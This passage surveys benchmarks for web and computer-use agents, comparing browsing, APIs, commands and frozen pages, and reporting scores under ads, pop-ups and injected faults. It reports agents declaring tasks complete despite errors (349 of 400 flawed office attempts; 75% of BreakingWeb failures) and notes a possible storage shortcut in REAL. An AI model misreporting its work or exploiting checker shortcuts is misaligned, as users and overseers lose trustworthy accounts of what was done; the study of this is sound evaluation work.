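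Advertising has also reached the tools that agents call. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it on only 0.57% of 101,363 open MCP endpoints. But of the 6,499 advertisements they examined, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. The rest lacked the cue that led agents in ACES to penalize sponsored products.

### What is specific to pages

Fake reviews, paid rankings and flattering descriptions can go into a table, and a designer could add them to a benchmark like TravelPlanner without building any webpages. Pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes are much harder to put in a table. An API could add an audio guide to an order by default, but a well-documented one would list that default as a named option. On a webpage, the agent has to notice the ticked box and untick it.

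The way an agent's software presents a page can also affect whether the page misleads the agent. SusBench tested Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, which supplies screenshots and page elements, and in Anthropic's software, which supplies only screenshots. With Browser Use, the model avoided 93.1% of pop-up advertisements but only 46.7% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. With screenshots alone, it avoided 65.5% of the pop-ups and 83.9% of the disguised advertisements.

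There were only about 30 tasks of each type, and no difference between two agents on a single type was statistically significant after Guo and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, the recordings suggest a plausible cause of the differences. Browser Use drew a box around a faint close button on a pop-up, which made the button easier to find. On a Starbucks page, it drew a box around a fake checkout button but not around the small word "Advertisement" just above it.

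## The same task through a webpage and through a structured interface

SusBench tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two kinds of software that presented pages differently, but the model had to use the pages in both. Other experiments remove the page and give the agent functions, a search index or a code tool for the same task. WorldTravel's comparison changed only how the agent read the facts, whereas these experiments also change how it finds and acts on them. The gaps they measure therefore come closer to the full difficulty that a webpage adds, but are harder to interpret because more things change at once.

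### How a matched comparison works

Suppose a model attempts N tasks through webpages and then attempts them again through a structured interface. It passes a tasks both ways, b tasks only through the structured interface and c tasks only through the pages. Its scores are:

- pages: (a + c) / N
- structured interface: (a + b) / N

The difference between them is (b − c) / N. A difference of zero could mean that the interface doesn't matter (b and c are both close to zero) or that each interface suits different tasks (b and c are both large).

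The same counts set a limit for an agent that can use either interface. If it always picks the right one for each task but never combines them, it passes (a + b + c) / N of the tasks, which can't be more than the sum of the two scores.

The difference in performance between the two interfaces measures the effect of the interface only if everything else stays the same, which is hard to arrange. The webpages come with the site, but somebody often has to build the structured interface for the experiment. That person decides which functions it has and how well its search works. The agent that calls functions may also run in different software from the agent that clicks, with different instructions and step limits.

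### WebArena with APIs

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, gave GPT-4o the WebArena tasks in three ways. A browsing agent read accessibility trees and clicked. An API agent wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs, with documentation to consult. A hybrid agent could browse or write code at each step. These are the shares of tasks they completed:

| Site | API functions | Browsing | APIs | Hybrid |
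|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop management | the same 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

In one task, the user asks how many commits (saved changes to code) a certain person made to a project. The browsing agent opened the list of commits, scrolled until it had used all 15 steps and answered zero. The API agent used three lines of Python to request the commits as JSON and count the ones with that person's name. Some of its advantage came from counting with code, which the browsing agent could not do.

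The API agent could do only what the APIs allowed. Song and colleagues checked a sample of 100 tasks and found 50 that nobody could complete with the APIs alone. The shop's management system, for example, had no function for deleting reviews. On the other 50, the agent succeeded 33 times, misunderstood the task six times and made faulty calls 11 times. Its success rate on the sample was therefore

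share of tasks the APIs cover × success on those tasks = 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33.

A better model could raise only the second number. To raise the first, somebody has to write more functions.

The forum came with 18 functions, but none for voting on a post. Song and colleagues added 13 more, modelled on the real Reddit, and the API agent's success rate there doubled from 9.4% to 18.9%. They wrote the functions without looking at the tasks, but half the forum score still depended on the experimenters' own work.

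The hybrid agent scored 51.9% on the forum tasks, while the browsing and API scores add up to only 29.3%, so picking the better interface each time can't explain its result. It may have done better by combining the two within a task. To delete a product's negative reviews, for instance, it got the product's address through the API and then dealt with the reviews on the page. It used both methods in 77.7% of all tasks. But it may also have browsed better than the browsing agent.

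The browsing agent was weak for its time. Two other agents that work through the page, AWM and SteP, scored 35.5% and 36.5% on WebArena in Song and colleagues' results. The hybrid agent beat them by only two to three points overall, and both beat it on the forum. SteP's prompts were inspired by WebArena's tasks, which helped it somewhat. Even so, the 24-point gain over browsing shows how much APIs helped one weak browsing agent, and a good one would probably have gained much less.

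### Four shops and four interfaces

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, first released in November 2025, uses the four shops of WebMall, which hold 4,421 product offers. The 91 tasks range from finding every offer for a particular processor to finding "compact keyboards that are best suited for working with a laptop remotely". Four models attempted them through four interfaces:

- The browsing agent clicks, types and keeps notes. The study labels this interface HTML, but the agent reads each page as an accessibility tree.
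- The index agent queries a search engine that has already copied the text of every page in all four shops. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- The MCP agent calls each shop's own functions, whose results differ in format from shop to shop.
- The NLWeb agent sends each shop a question in ordinary language and gets back product records in one shared format.

Every agent except the browsing agent fills the shopping cart and checks out by calling functions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

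| Interface | All tasks | Specific product | Vague request | Cheapest offer | Cart and checkout | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 241,000 | 291 |
| Index | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 47,000 | 50 |
| MCP | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 140,000 | 62 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 71,000 | 53 |

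Browsing agents were much worse at finding specific products, but they scored slightly higher than the index and MCP agents on vague requests. Perhaps an agent that browses a shop's categories and product pages learns what is on offer, which helps when it doesn't know exactly what to look for. Nobody tested that explanation. There were also only 19 vague tasks, so the differences in scores on them could easily be noise.

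The browsing agent also had to use each shop's own free-text search box, whereas the other three agents searched with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so their queries could match product descriptions that used different words. The index agent had the further advantage of searching all four shops with one query. Some of the gap in F1 may therefore come from better search, and a shop could add embedding search to its search box without offering agents any functions. Testing the browsing agent with that search box would show how much of the gap is due to search.

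The gap was also smaller for the strongest model. The April 2026 version of *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, which covers only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, reports that GPT-5 fully completed 69% of the tasks by browsing, 73% through MCP or NLWeb, and 79% with the index. Compared with browsing, it completed about four more tasks through MCP or NLWeb and about nine more with the index. On the cheapest-offer tasks, GPT-5 completed more by browsing (75%) than through any other interface.

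Browsing has improved since then. A 2026 revision of *WebMall* tested GPT-5.4 with the accessibility tree. The model scored an F1 of 85% on vague requests, higher than GPT-5 had scored through any of the four interfaces. It also completed every cart and checkout task, compared with 67% for GPT-5 when browsing. On specific products, it scored 85%, still below the 96% GPT-5 had reached with structured interfaces. The revision has no GPT-5.4 results for the structured interfaces, so it doesn't show whether the overall gap has closed.

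In the revision, GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 55% on vague requests and 37% on cheapest offers when it got only screenshots, without the tree. Webpages would have compared far worse with the other interfaces if the browsing agent had worked from screenshots.

The difference in token use is clearer than the difference in scores. The browsing agent took 23 steps per task on average, and each step added another page to the model's input. Structured results aren't always short, though. Claude Sonnet 4 used about 232,000 tokens per task through MCP, compared with 284,000 when browsing and 46,000 through NLWeb.

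The index used the fewest tokens and had the highest average score, but it contains saved copies of pages. If the search engine last visited the museum's booking page yesterday, the agent could find a 10:30 slot that sold out this morning.

### Office work from screenshots alone

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives results for much newer models. The firm wrote 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, sees only screenshots, and acts by clicking and typing. These programs draw much of their interface on a canvas, so even an agent with access to the page's code couldn't have read the spreadsheet cells from it. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

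GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Five models, including Terra, Sol and Opus, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder but found none that was fair and separated the top models.

For the structured version, the firm removed the browser and gave the models the same briefs and files, along with tools for running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, using code cost about 80% less for Terra and about 90% less for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

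The small gap in scores comes almost entirely from two tasks in which the model has to follow a drawn line. Opus scored 100% on the other 50. Losing 2% of the points over 52 tasks is equivalent to failing one whole task, so Opus got only about half the points on those two. Using the screen therefore lowered its score substantially on line following but not on most office work.

Artificial Analysis also audited the errors of seven models. Misread values caused 48% to 100% of the lost points, depending on the model. For four models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time, so a second attempt wouldn't have helped with those.

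The agents made these errors despite clicking correctly, and they rarely mentioned them. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. Artificial Analysis counted 400 completed attempts that lost points, and in 349 of them the agent described the job as done in its closing report and mentioned no shortcomings. Someone who relied on these reports would have missed most of the mistakes.

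### When the screen wins

Agents don't always do better with code and functions. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for agents to operate desktop programs. With a graphical user interface (GUI), the agent gets screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard. With a command-line interface (CLI), it types commands and gets text back. The 440 tasks cover 18 programs, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and the Chrome browser. Both kinds of agent got the same instructions and starting files, and the same program checked their results.

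The commands came from CLI-Anything, a project that wraps existing software in sets of commands for agents. Agents had to make all changes through these commands and couldn't edit the files directly.

| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

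Every model that attempted the tasks both ways did far better with the screen. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a comparison between two different models, one scoring 59.1% with the screen and GPT-5.5 scoring 48.2% without it. This understates the screen's advantage because GPT-5.5 is the newer model.

The main reason is that the commands were incomplete. In one task, agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. Every screen agent did this through the audio editor's menus, but every command agent failed because the available commands couldn't reliably create the labels. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of GPT-5.5's failures with commands and attributed 93.8% of them to missing or faulty commands.

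The screen agents failed for other reasons. In 61.3% of 80 failures by GPT-5.4, the agent carried out the steps wrongly or incompletely, and in the rest it did not find the right control. One task requires a four-page diagram with labelled boxes and arrows. The command agents created the pages and boxes directly, but the screen agents ran out of steps partway through.

Giving an agent detailed written steps, including which menus to use, barely improved its success rate. On 176 tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task, though the agent finished about 20% faster. Manuals also helped only modestly in WebRetriever.

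To estimate how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the commands with everything the checking program looked for. By its estimate, the commands could reliably satisfy 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired the commands until they could satisfy every check, and its success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The 37.6% estimate is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 had already passed every check on nearly half the tasks before the repairs.

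Zhou and colleagues point out that comparing the repaired commands with the screen isn't fair, because GPT-5.5 had seen what the test would check. Even with the repaired commands, the agent failed three tasks in ten, so a complete set of commands isn't enough. On the Chrome tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 35.3% both before and after the repairs, while GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% with the screen. The percentages imply only 17 Chrome tasks, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

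*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same result. On 343 tasks in 14 programs suitable for commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% with the screen and 67.2% with commands. That gap is about 20 tasks, with a simple 95% interval from 1 point in favour of commands to 13 points in favour of the screen. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% with the screen. Commands were much faster, taking Claude Sonnet 4.6 141 seconds per task compared with 622 for the screen.

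The two studies aren't independent evidence. *GUI vs. CLI* adapted its tasks from OpenComputer, used the same source of commands and shares several authors with it.

### Why the gap changes direction

Here are the five comparisons side by side, each with the same model or models on both interfaces:

| Comparison | Change from page or screen to structured interface | What the structured interface was |
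|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, GPT-4o | +14 points | the sites' APIs, with some functions added |
| *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, GPT-5 | +4 to +10 points | functions and an index built for the study |
| Artificial Analysis, top models | +2 to +3 points | code that works directly on the files |
| Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6 points | ready-made commands, plus the agent's own scripts |
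| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | −35 points | ready-made commands only |

The points don't all measure the same thing, because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit and the others count completed tasks. The results still show fairly clearly that structured interfaces do well when their functions cover the tasks, or when the agent can write code to fill the gaps. The shop functions covered the WebMall tasks because the researchers built them for those shops. In the office tests, the agent didn't need ready-made functions because it could open and edit the files with its own code.

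Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both command-line studies, which allows a rough check on this explanation. It did 6 points worse with commands when it could also write scripts, and 24 points worse when it couldn't. The tasks differed between the studies, so scripts may not explain the whole difference.

A program's screen also supplies information that a command may leave out. When a person adds an object through a menu, the program gives it a default name and an internal identifier, but an agent that creates the same object by command may have to supply both. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that built the right object but gave it the wrong identifier, so the checking program rejected it.

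An experiment with a structured interface also tests how well the interface was built. A museum could offer agents a function that lists ticket slots but omits the ones for school groups, and an agent booking for a school group would then do worse with the function than with the booking page. That result wouldn't show that pages are easier to use than good functions.

### Should agents have to click at all?

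Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should mostly stop clicking. They want websites to offer typed actions called "web verbs", which are functions with specified inputs, labelled outputs and documented behaviour. An agent would combine these verbs into a short program, and anyone could check afterwards what it had asked for and received.

A structured interface can work without an official API. Jiang and colleagues' example for Google Maps, `get_direction`, is a script that opens the site, types in the start and destination, selects driving and reads the result off the page. The agent supplies two places and gets back a time, a distance and a route. A maintained script does the clicking, so a model doesn't have to work out each step again for every user.

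One of their examples is a trip to Anchorage. The user wants hotels ranked by their total distance to all the chosen museums, which for a hotel h is

D(h) = Σₘ d(h, m), summed over the museums m.

With verbs, the agent wrote a loop that looked up every distance and added them. A browsing agent instead entered the museums as stops on one route and used the route's length, which can reverse the ranking of the hotels. Suppose three museums stand along a road, 4 km apart. A hotel beside the middle museum has a total distance of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 km, and a hotel beside the first has 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 km, so the middle hotel ranks higher. But a route through all three museums is 12 km from the middle hotel, because the traveller has to double back, and 8 km from the hotel beside the first.

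In another example, the task is to furnish a flat for $1,000, choosing one of three candidates for each of seven items. A program can check all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations and find the best-rated one within the budget. The browsing agent picked items one at a time until it had overspent, and left some categories empty.

In the hotel example, the browsing agent used the map correctly but calculated the wrong thing, and the other failure wasn't a clicking error either. A code tool for its sums might have fixed both problems without verbs, although the agent would still have had to collect the distances and prices from pages. Jiang and colleagues also didn't run a matched comparison. They report that verbs completed more than 100 tasks without a failure, but they had written the verbs for those sites themselves, and they give no score for a browsing agent on the same tasks.

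They also claim that long series of clicks will stay unreliable however good models become, because small errors build up. The office results count against this, since most of those tasks allowed 120 turns and the best models did almost as well by clicking as with code. Their argument about cost is better supported. Code cut the price of an attempt by at least half and saved the most on the longest tasks.

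Jiang and colleagues largely accept the objection that many services offer only pages. They write that public APIs often cover searching and looking things up, but not the steps that complete a task. A travel site might provide flights and prices through an API but handle seats, baggage and refunds only on its pages. Some actions depend on the user being signed in or on what is already in the basket. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* favours APIs based on its own tests, but calls their widespread adoption uncertain.

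Script-based verbs are meant to get around this, since anyone can write a script for an existing page. But the script breaks when the site changes its layout, so Jiang and colleagues propose a new HTML label that sites would promise to keep stable. They expect coverage to start with common, important operations and grow as more people use agents. That seems plausible for large shops and airlines, but less so for a small museum's booking page.

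Steelman Labs, a startup, makes the opposite case in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), pointing out that most intellectual work happens inside software and that people want agents to do things like file taxes on a government website. Agents mostly avoid such interfaces when they can find a workaround. The startup thinks older benchmarks made this easy because most offered fairly static environments with clean text versions of the screen.

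The two titles, "solved" and "far from solved", contradict each other less than they seem to. Steelman Labs cites a best result of 20.6% on OSWorld-V2, a benchmark of long computer tasks that counts only complete successes. Artificial Analysis tests models on three office programs and gives partial credit. The models it tested are also newer, since the OSWorld-V2 figure dates from July 2026 or before. The office scores show that the best models can click accurately, but not that they can finish a long job in unfamiliar software.

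If agents do avoid the interface, a designer who wants to measure clicking has to block the other routes. Zhou and colleagues used prompt instructions for this, which an agent could ignore. Artificial Analysis gave its browser agents no other tools. A designer who only wants to know whether the job gets done should allow every route, but then a high score may not show whether the agent can use a page.

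Agents may also be able to get structured data from pages without waiting for anyone to write functions. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with existing kinds of access. Agents that got only the cleaned text of a page struggled to operate websites, because the cleaning often removed details of buttons and input fields. An agent with both a text search tool and a browser completed 74.0% of 100 tasks from a revised version of WebArena, compared with an average of 54.7% for browsing agents. But its input was about seven times as long per call, partly because it kept checking the same page in both formats.

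Kim and colleagues then built a system that uses fixed rules to convert each page into labelled objects. A dropdown menu, for example, becomes a "select" action labelled "clothing size", with its list of options. Their agent completed 67.9% of tasks on the revised WebArena. An agent with separate tools for searching, browsing and reading saved files completed 57.8%, at nearly the same cost.

The website owners didn't have to cooperate, but because the rules work from HTML, the system would probably miss what an accessibility tree misses, such as cells drawn on a canvas or a button shown as unavailable only by its grey colour.

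## Live sites, self-hosted copies and frozen pages

Comparing two agents or two interfaces requires the same pages in every run. On the museum's real website, the 10:30 slot could be free for the first agent and sold out when the second tries an hour later. Someone would also have to pay for any tickets the agents booked. Designers can use live sites and accept some differences between runs, install working copies of open-source sites, build replicas of commercial sites, or freeze a collection of pages.

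### Live websites

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 public websites, including Amazon, Google Maps and ESPN. Online-Mind2Web (Xue and colleagues, 2025) has 300 tasks on 136 sites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes both as read-only because the agent looks things up but doesn't order or submit anything. Testers therefore have little to reset between runs. The right answer can still change, since the price of the cheapest flight to Rome, for example, may be different next week. Both benchmarks use language models to judge attempts, and Online-Mind2Web also uses people.

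ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, and its agents do buy things, book appointments and apply for jobs. It works like this:

1. A person carries out each task in advance and identifies the web request that would complete it, such as the one that the browser sends when someone clicks "Place order".
2. The agent attempts the same task on the live site, starting with a fresh browser profile.
3. A program watches the browser's outgoing requests. When the agent triggers the final one, the program saves its contents and blocks it.
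4. A language model compares the agent's run and the saved request with the person's.

The program lets all other requests through, so the forms work as they would for a customer. It blocked the right request in all 153 human runs.

This only works if a single request completes the task. Zhang and colleagues left out subscriptions, sites that require a phone code or government ID, and tasks with an irreversible step partway through. The agent also never gets the site's reply to its final request. If the museum's last ticket sold while the agent was filling in the form, the museum would reject the booking, but ClawBench couldn't test what the agent did next.

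TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard covers a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. It has separate scores for whether the agent sent the right kind of request and whether the request's contents were correct. The only agent listed sent the right kind of request on 63 tasks but filled it in correctly on only 24, so a test that checked only whether the agent submitted the form would have more than doubled its score.

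### Why live scores are hard to repeat

A website's owner can redesign it or drop a product at any time. Many sites also run A/B tests, which give different visitors different versions of a page, and adapt their content to the visitor's country or account. Two laboratories that run the same agent at the same time may therefore test it on different pages.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee exact reproduction. They left out sites that work only in some regions, and they keep a video, screenshots, network traffic and the agent's messages from every run. Others can use these records to check an old verdict after the site has changed, but they can't rerun the old test.

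Changes to a site can also make a task impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) attributes 4.7% of 150 failed runs on five benchmarks to broken tasks, though tasks can break for reasons other than site changes.

Commercial sites often try to block automated visitors, for example with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy only for people. In ClawBench, an agent that can't get past such a barrier usually fails the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser calls on tasks it passed and 120 on tasks it failed, with a maximum of 354. Zhang and colleagues report that in many failed runs, the agent was stuck in a loop, retrying at an anti-bot wall, capturing the page again or trying to reach the final step. They also found that agents type unnaturally and lack normal mouse movements, which may make them easier to detect.

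A low score on live sites can mean that the model planned badly or that the site recognised it as a program. The cause may not matter to someone deciding whether to use an agent, since the task fails either way, but someone comparing two models needs to know it, especially if their software handles barriers differently. WebVoyager's agent, for example, goes to Google when it encounters an error or a CAPTCHA.

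### Copies that testers can reset

WebArena avoids these problems by running open-source websites in Docker, which packages a program together with everything it needs to run. An agent can delete a review or place an order because the tester can reset the site afterward by deleting the used copy and starting a new one from the original package. Many tasks share a site, so without a reset, deleting a product's negative reviews in one task would change the correct answer in a later task that involves counting them.

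The reference answers don't go out of date as long as testers reset the sites. Resetting doesn't fix an answer that was wrong from the start, like the one for the shopping task that WebArena wrongly treats as impossible. Installing the sites also takes some effort. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 GB, according to Ishmam and Marino. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) ran only 660 of the 812 tasks in *WAREX* because they had trouble setting up the map site.

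Researchers can't install their own copies of commercial websites such as Airbnb, so *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) uses replicas of 11 of them, including Staynb for Airbnb and Omnizon for Amazon. In one of the 112 tasks, the agent has to find the last place the user stayed in London, book it for 12 to 14 December and send the landlord a message. The replicas store an agent's changes in the browser, so one agent can't affect another's run, and opening `/clear` deletes the changes. When the agent finishes, a program compares the stored data from before and after the run. If the task is to answer a question, a language model judges the answer.

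Garg and colleagues also fixed the prices, the availability and the date. A request for 12 to 14 December therefore stays valid on Staynb, whereas on a live site it fails once December is over. Testers can add a slow connection or an error, such as a taxi app failing to find a driver, which they couldn't arrange on Uber itself.

REAL leaves out some of the difficulty of commercial sites, since the agent is already signed in, some of the data is AI-generated, and there are no CAPTCHAs. Garg and colleagues criticise WebArena because agents can exploit shortcuts there that wouldn't exist on real sites. Their own benchmark may have such a shortcut too, because REAL lets an agent run any code in the browser, where the replicas keep their data. An agent could in principle write a finished booking straight into storage without using the page.

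The office tasks from Artificial Analysis are partway between a live site and a self-hosted copy. The testers put their own files in a real OneDrive folder, so the contents stay the same, but Microsoft could move a button before the next run.

### Frozen pages and remembered answers

A simpler way to keep pages from changing is to save them, as Mind2Web does with its recordings and WorldTravel with its synthetic pages. For *VeriTrip*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) saved 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States, from travel portals, official tourism sites and travellers' posts. They removed advertisements and personal information but deliberately kept outdated opinions and contradictory reviews. The agent gets a travel request and a photo, often heavily cropped, of a place to visit. It searches the collection by text or image, reads documents and writes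 an itinerary.

Xu and colleagues also extracted about 74,000 facts into a database that the agent can't access, and people checked each one against the documents. A program then looks up details from the plan, such as flight numbers and hotel names. The documents and the facts come from the same period, so they can't drift apart. (Some checks are lenient. The example code for a $2,000 budget accepts a plan that costs $3,000.)

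The disadvantage is that agents can't buy anything and nothing ever sells out. Xu and colleagues warn against extending their results to live booking. VeriTrip also doesn't test whether an agent can operate a calendar or menu, because it supplies the text of documents instead of working pages. For restaurants, it even provides functions that return structured records.

Pages that never change are also easier for a model to learn. The tasks and their solutions can end up in its training data, or it may already know the facts, such as a famous museum's opening hours. VeriTrip can catch details that the agent invented, because they won't match the database. But it can't distinguish a fact the agent looked up from one it remembered correctly, since both match. TravelPlanner protects against this better because its prices and restaurant locations are made up.

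On live sites, an agent might also find published solutions during a run. *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard at Princeton, encrypts its downloadable recordings, which makes them less likely to end up in search results or training sets. TIGER-Lab encourages ClawBench submitters to publish their recordings so that others can audit them. This makes cheating and errors easier to find, but it also makes the solutions public. It is hard to say how much leaks have raised any of these scores, because a leaked answer looks the same as one the agent found itself.

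### Putting the web's problems into a copy

A copied site can have fewer problems than a live one, but a tester can add a realistic problem and run the same tasks with and without it. This is also a matched comparison, except that here the website changes and the agent's interface stays the same.

TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino's set of three websites in six designs, makes a fairly mild change, because people can complete about 97% of the tasks in any of the designs. Untrained text-based agents also varied by only a few points. The results were quite different when Ishmam and Marino trained a small model, Qwen-3 4B, on one design and tested it on another:

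| Training | Tested on the oldest design | Tested on a present-day design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Oldest design only | 23.0% | 9.7% |
| Present-day design only | 13.6% | 20.1% |
| Five designs, including both | 31.7% | 31.0% |

The model trained only on the oldest design scored 13 points lower on the present-day design than on the oldest one, and did worse there than it had without training. The model trained on five designs scored 29.7% on an unseen sixth, compared with 23.0% without training. Each design has only about 100 test goals, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The 13-point drop is still a reason for caution about any agent trained on WebArena, whose sites always look the same.

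Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, changed how the sites work as well as how they look. They used an AI agent to build ten websites, checked these by hand, and tested eight models on 149 tasks. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field, so it includes partial credit. These are averages over the eight models:

| Condition | Score | Drop in points |
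|---|---|---|
| Unchanged site | 53.9% | |
| Decoys and clutter in the page's code | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46.2% | 7.7 |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% | 8.1 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 10.9 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and a note explains this | 31.3% | 22.6 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% | 27.7 |

(Bai and colleagues' text gives the first average as 54.3%, but the individual scores average 53.9%.)

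The change that caused the biggest drops is probably the least realistic, since few websites outside file managers require a double click. Agents may also have run out of steps. They had 100 per task, and without the explanation each model averaged between 82 and 98. The human testers passed every checkpoint in every condition and never averaged more than about ten steps. But the agents were already struggling on the unchanged sites, where they needed between 49 and 80 steps and people needed seven.

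Kara and colleagues tested how agents handle failed connections. Their tool, WAREX, sits between the agent and the website and can replace a page with an error message. It needs no changes to the benchmark, so they used it on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager. They ran GPT-4o in a different agent for each benchmark. They also tried instructing the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
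|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

With a network error, GPT-4o lost 8.7 points on WebArena, 12.5 on REAL and 40 on WebVoyager. On WebArena it took only about three steps per task instead of 13, which suggests that it mostly gave up. The instruction recovered nearly all the losses on WebVoyager, so the agent could evidently deal with the error there but didn't try unprompted. On REAL the instruction made almost no difference: the agent completed one task fewer after network errors and two more after server errors. The paper is inconsistent about the instruction's effect on WebVoyager's server errors, giving a gain of 0.25% in the text and 11 points in the table. GPT-4o is an old model,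 and newer ones may refresh the page without being told.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites. The agent attempts each task on an unchanged site and on a changed one. The changes include phishing emails, slow replies, clicks that do nothing and a "Saved" message when the server has saved nothing. Each change has to leave some sign that the agent can detect and some way to finish the task. A program checks the data on the server, regardless of what the agent reports.

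| Tested | Unchanged | Changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |
| People, first attempt at 140 of the tasks | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |

The models ran in Browser Use, which gave them the page as text. The same site changes lowered the scores of three screenshot-only agents by 5 to 18 points, but those agents had scored only 10% to 34% before the changes.

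Chance variation between an agent's attempts probably explains only a small part of the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41.7% of the tasks it had solved on the unchanged sites, a loss of about 30 points, but its score fell by 27.6 points. It must therefore have solved tasks worth about 2.5 points only on the changed site. Those successes were presumably luck, and chance failures are unlikely to account for many more points. The 10-point drop for humans is less certain, with a simple 95% interval of roughly zero to 20 points. People were probably affected less than the agents, but the size of the difference is unclear.

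The largest drops, about 33 points on average, came from changes that required agents to back out of a dead end or check that an action had worked. In 75% of all failures on the changed sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. This difficulty isn't really specific to pages, since a table-based benchmark could include a function that returns "success" and changes nothing.

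### Current scores on live and controlled sites

The highest scores now come from controlled settings, but the models in those tests are also newer:

| Benchmark | Pages | Model and agent software | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, office tasks | Microsoft's live software with the testers' files | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, with tools built on Browser Use | December 2026 | 98%, with partial credit |
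| WebArena-Pro | self-hosted | GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex; Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 2026 | 62.3% |
| BreakingWeb, unchanged sites | self-hosted | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Browser Use | 2026 | 72.1% |
| REAL | replicas | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in REAL's own agent | 2025 | 41.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web | live | GPT-5 in SeeAct | model from August 2025 | 42.3% |
| ClawBench, first task set | live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | April 2026 | 33.3% |
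| ClawBench, second task set | live | Owl Alpha in OpenClaw | undated | 18.5% |

Artificial Analysis writes that the best models are also close to saturating other public browser benchmarks. WebArena-Pro seems to be an exception. The Princeton leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web has stopped adding new models, so its top score is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The leaderboard also has another entry for GPT-5, at 32.0%, apparently with different agent software.

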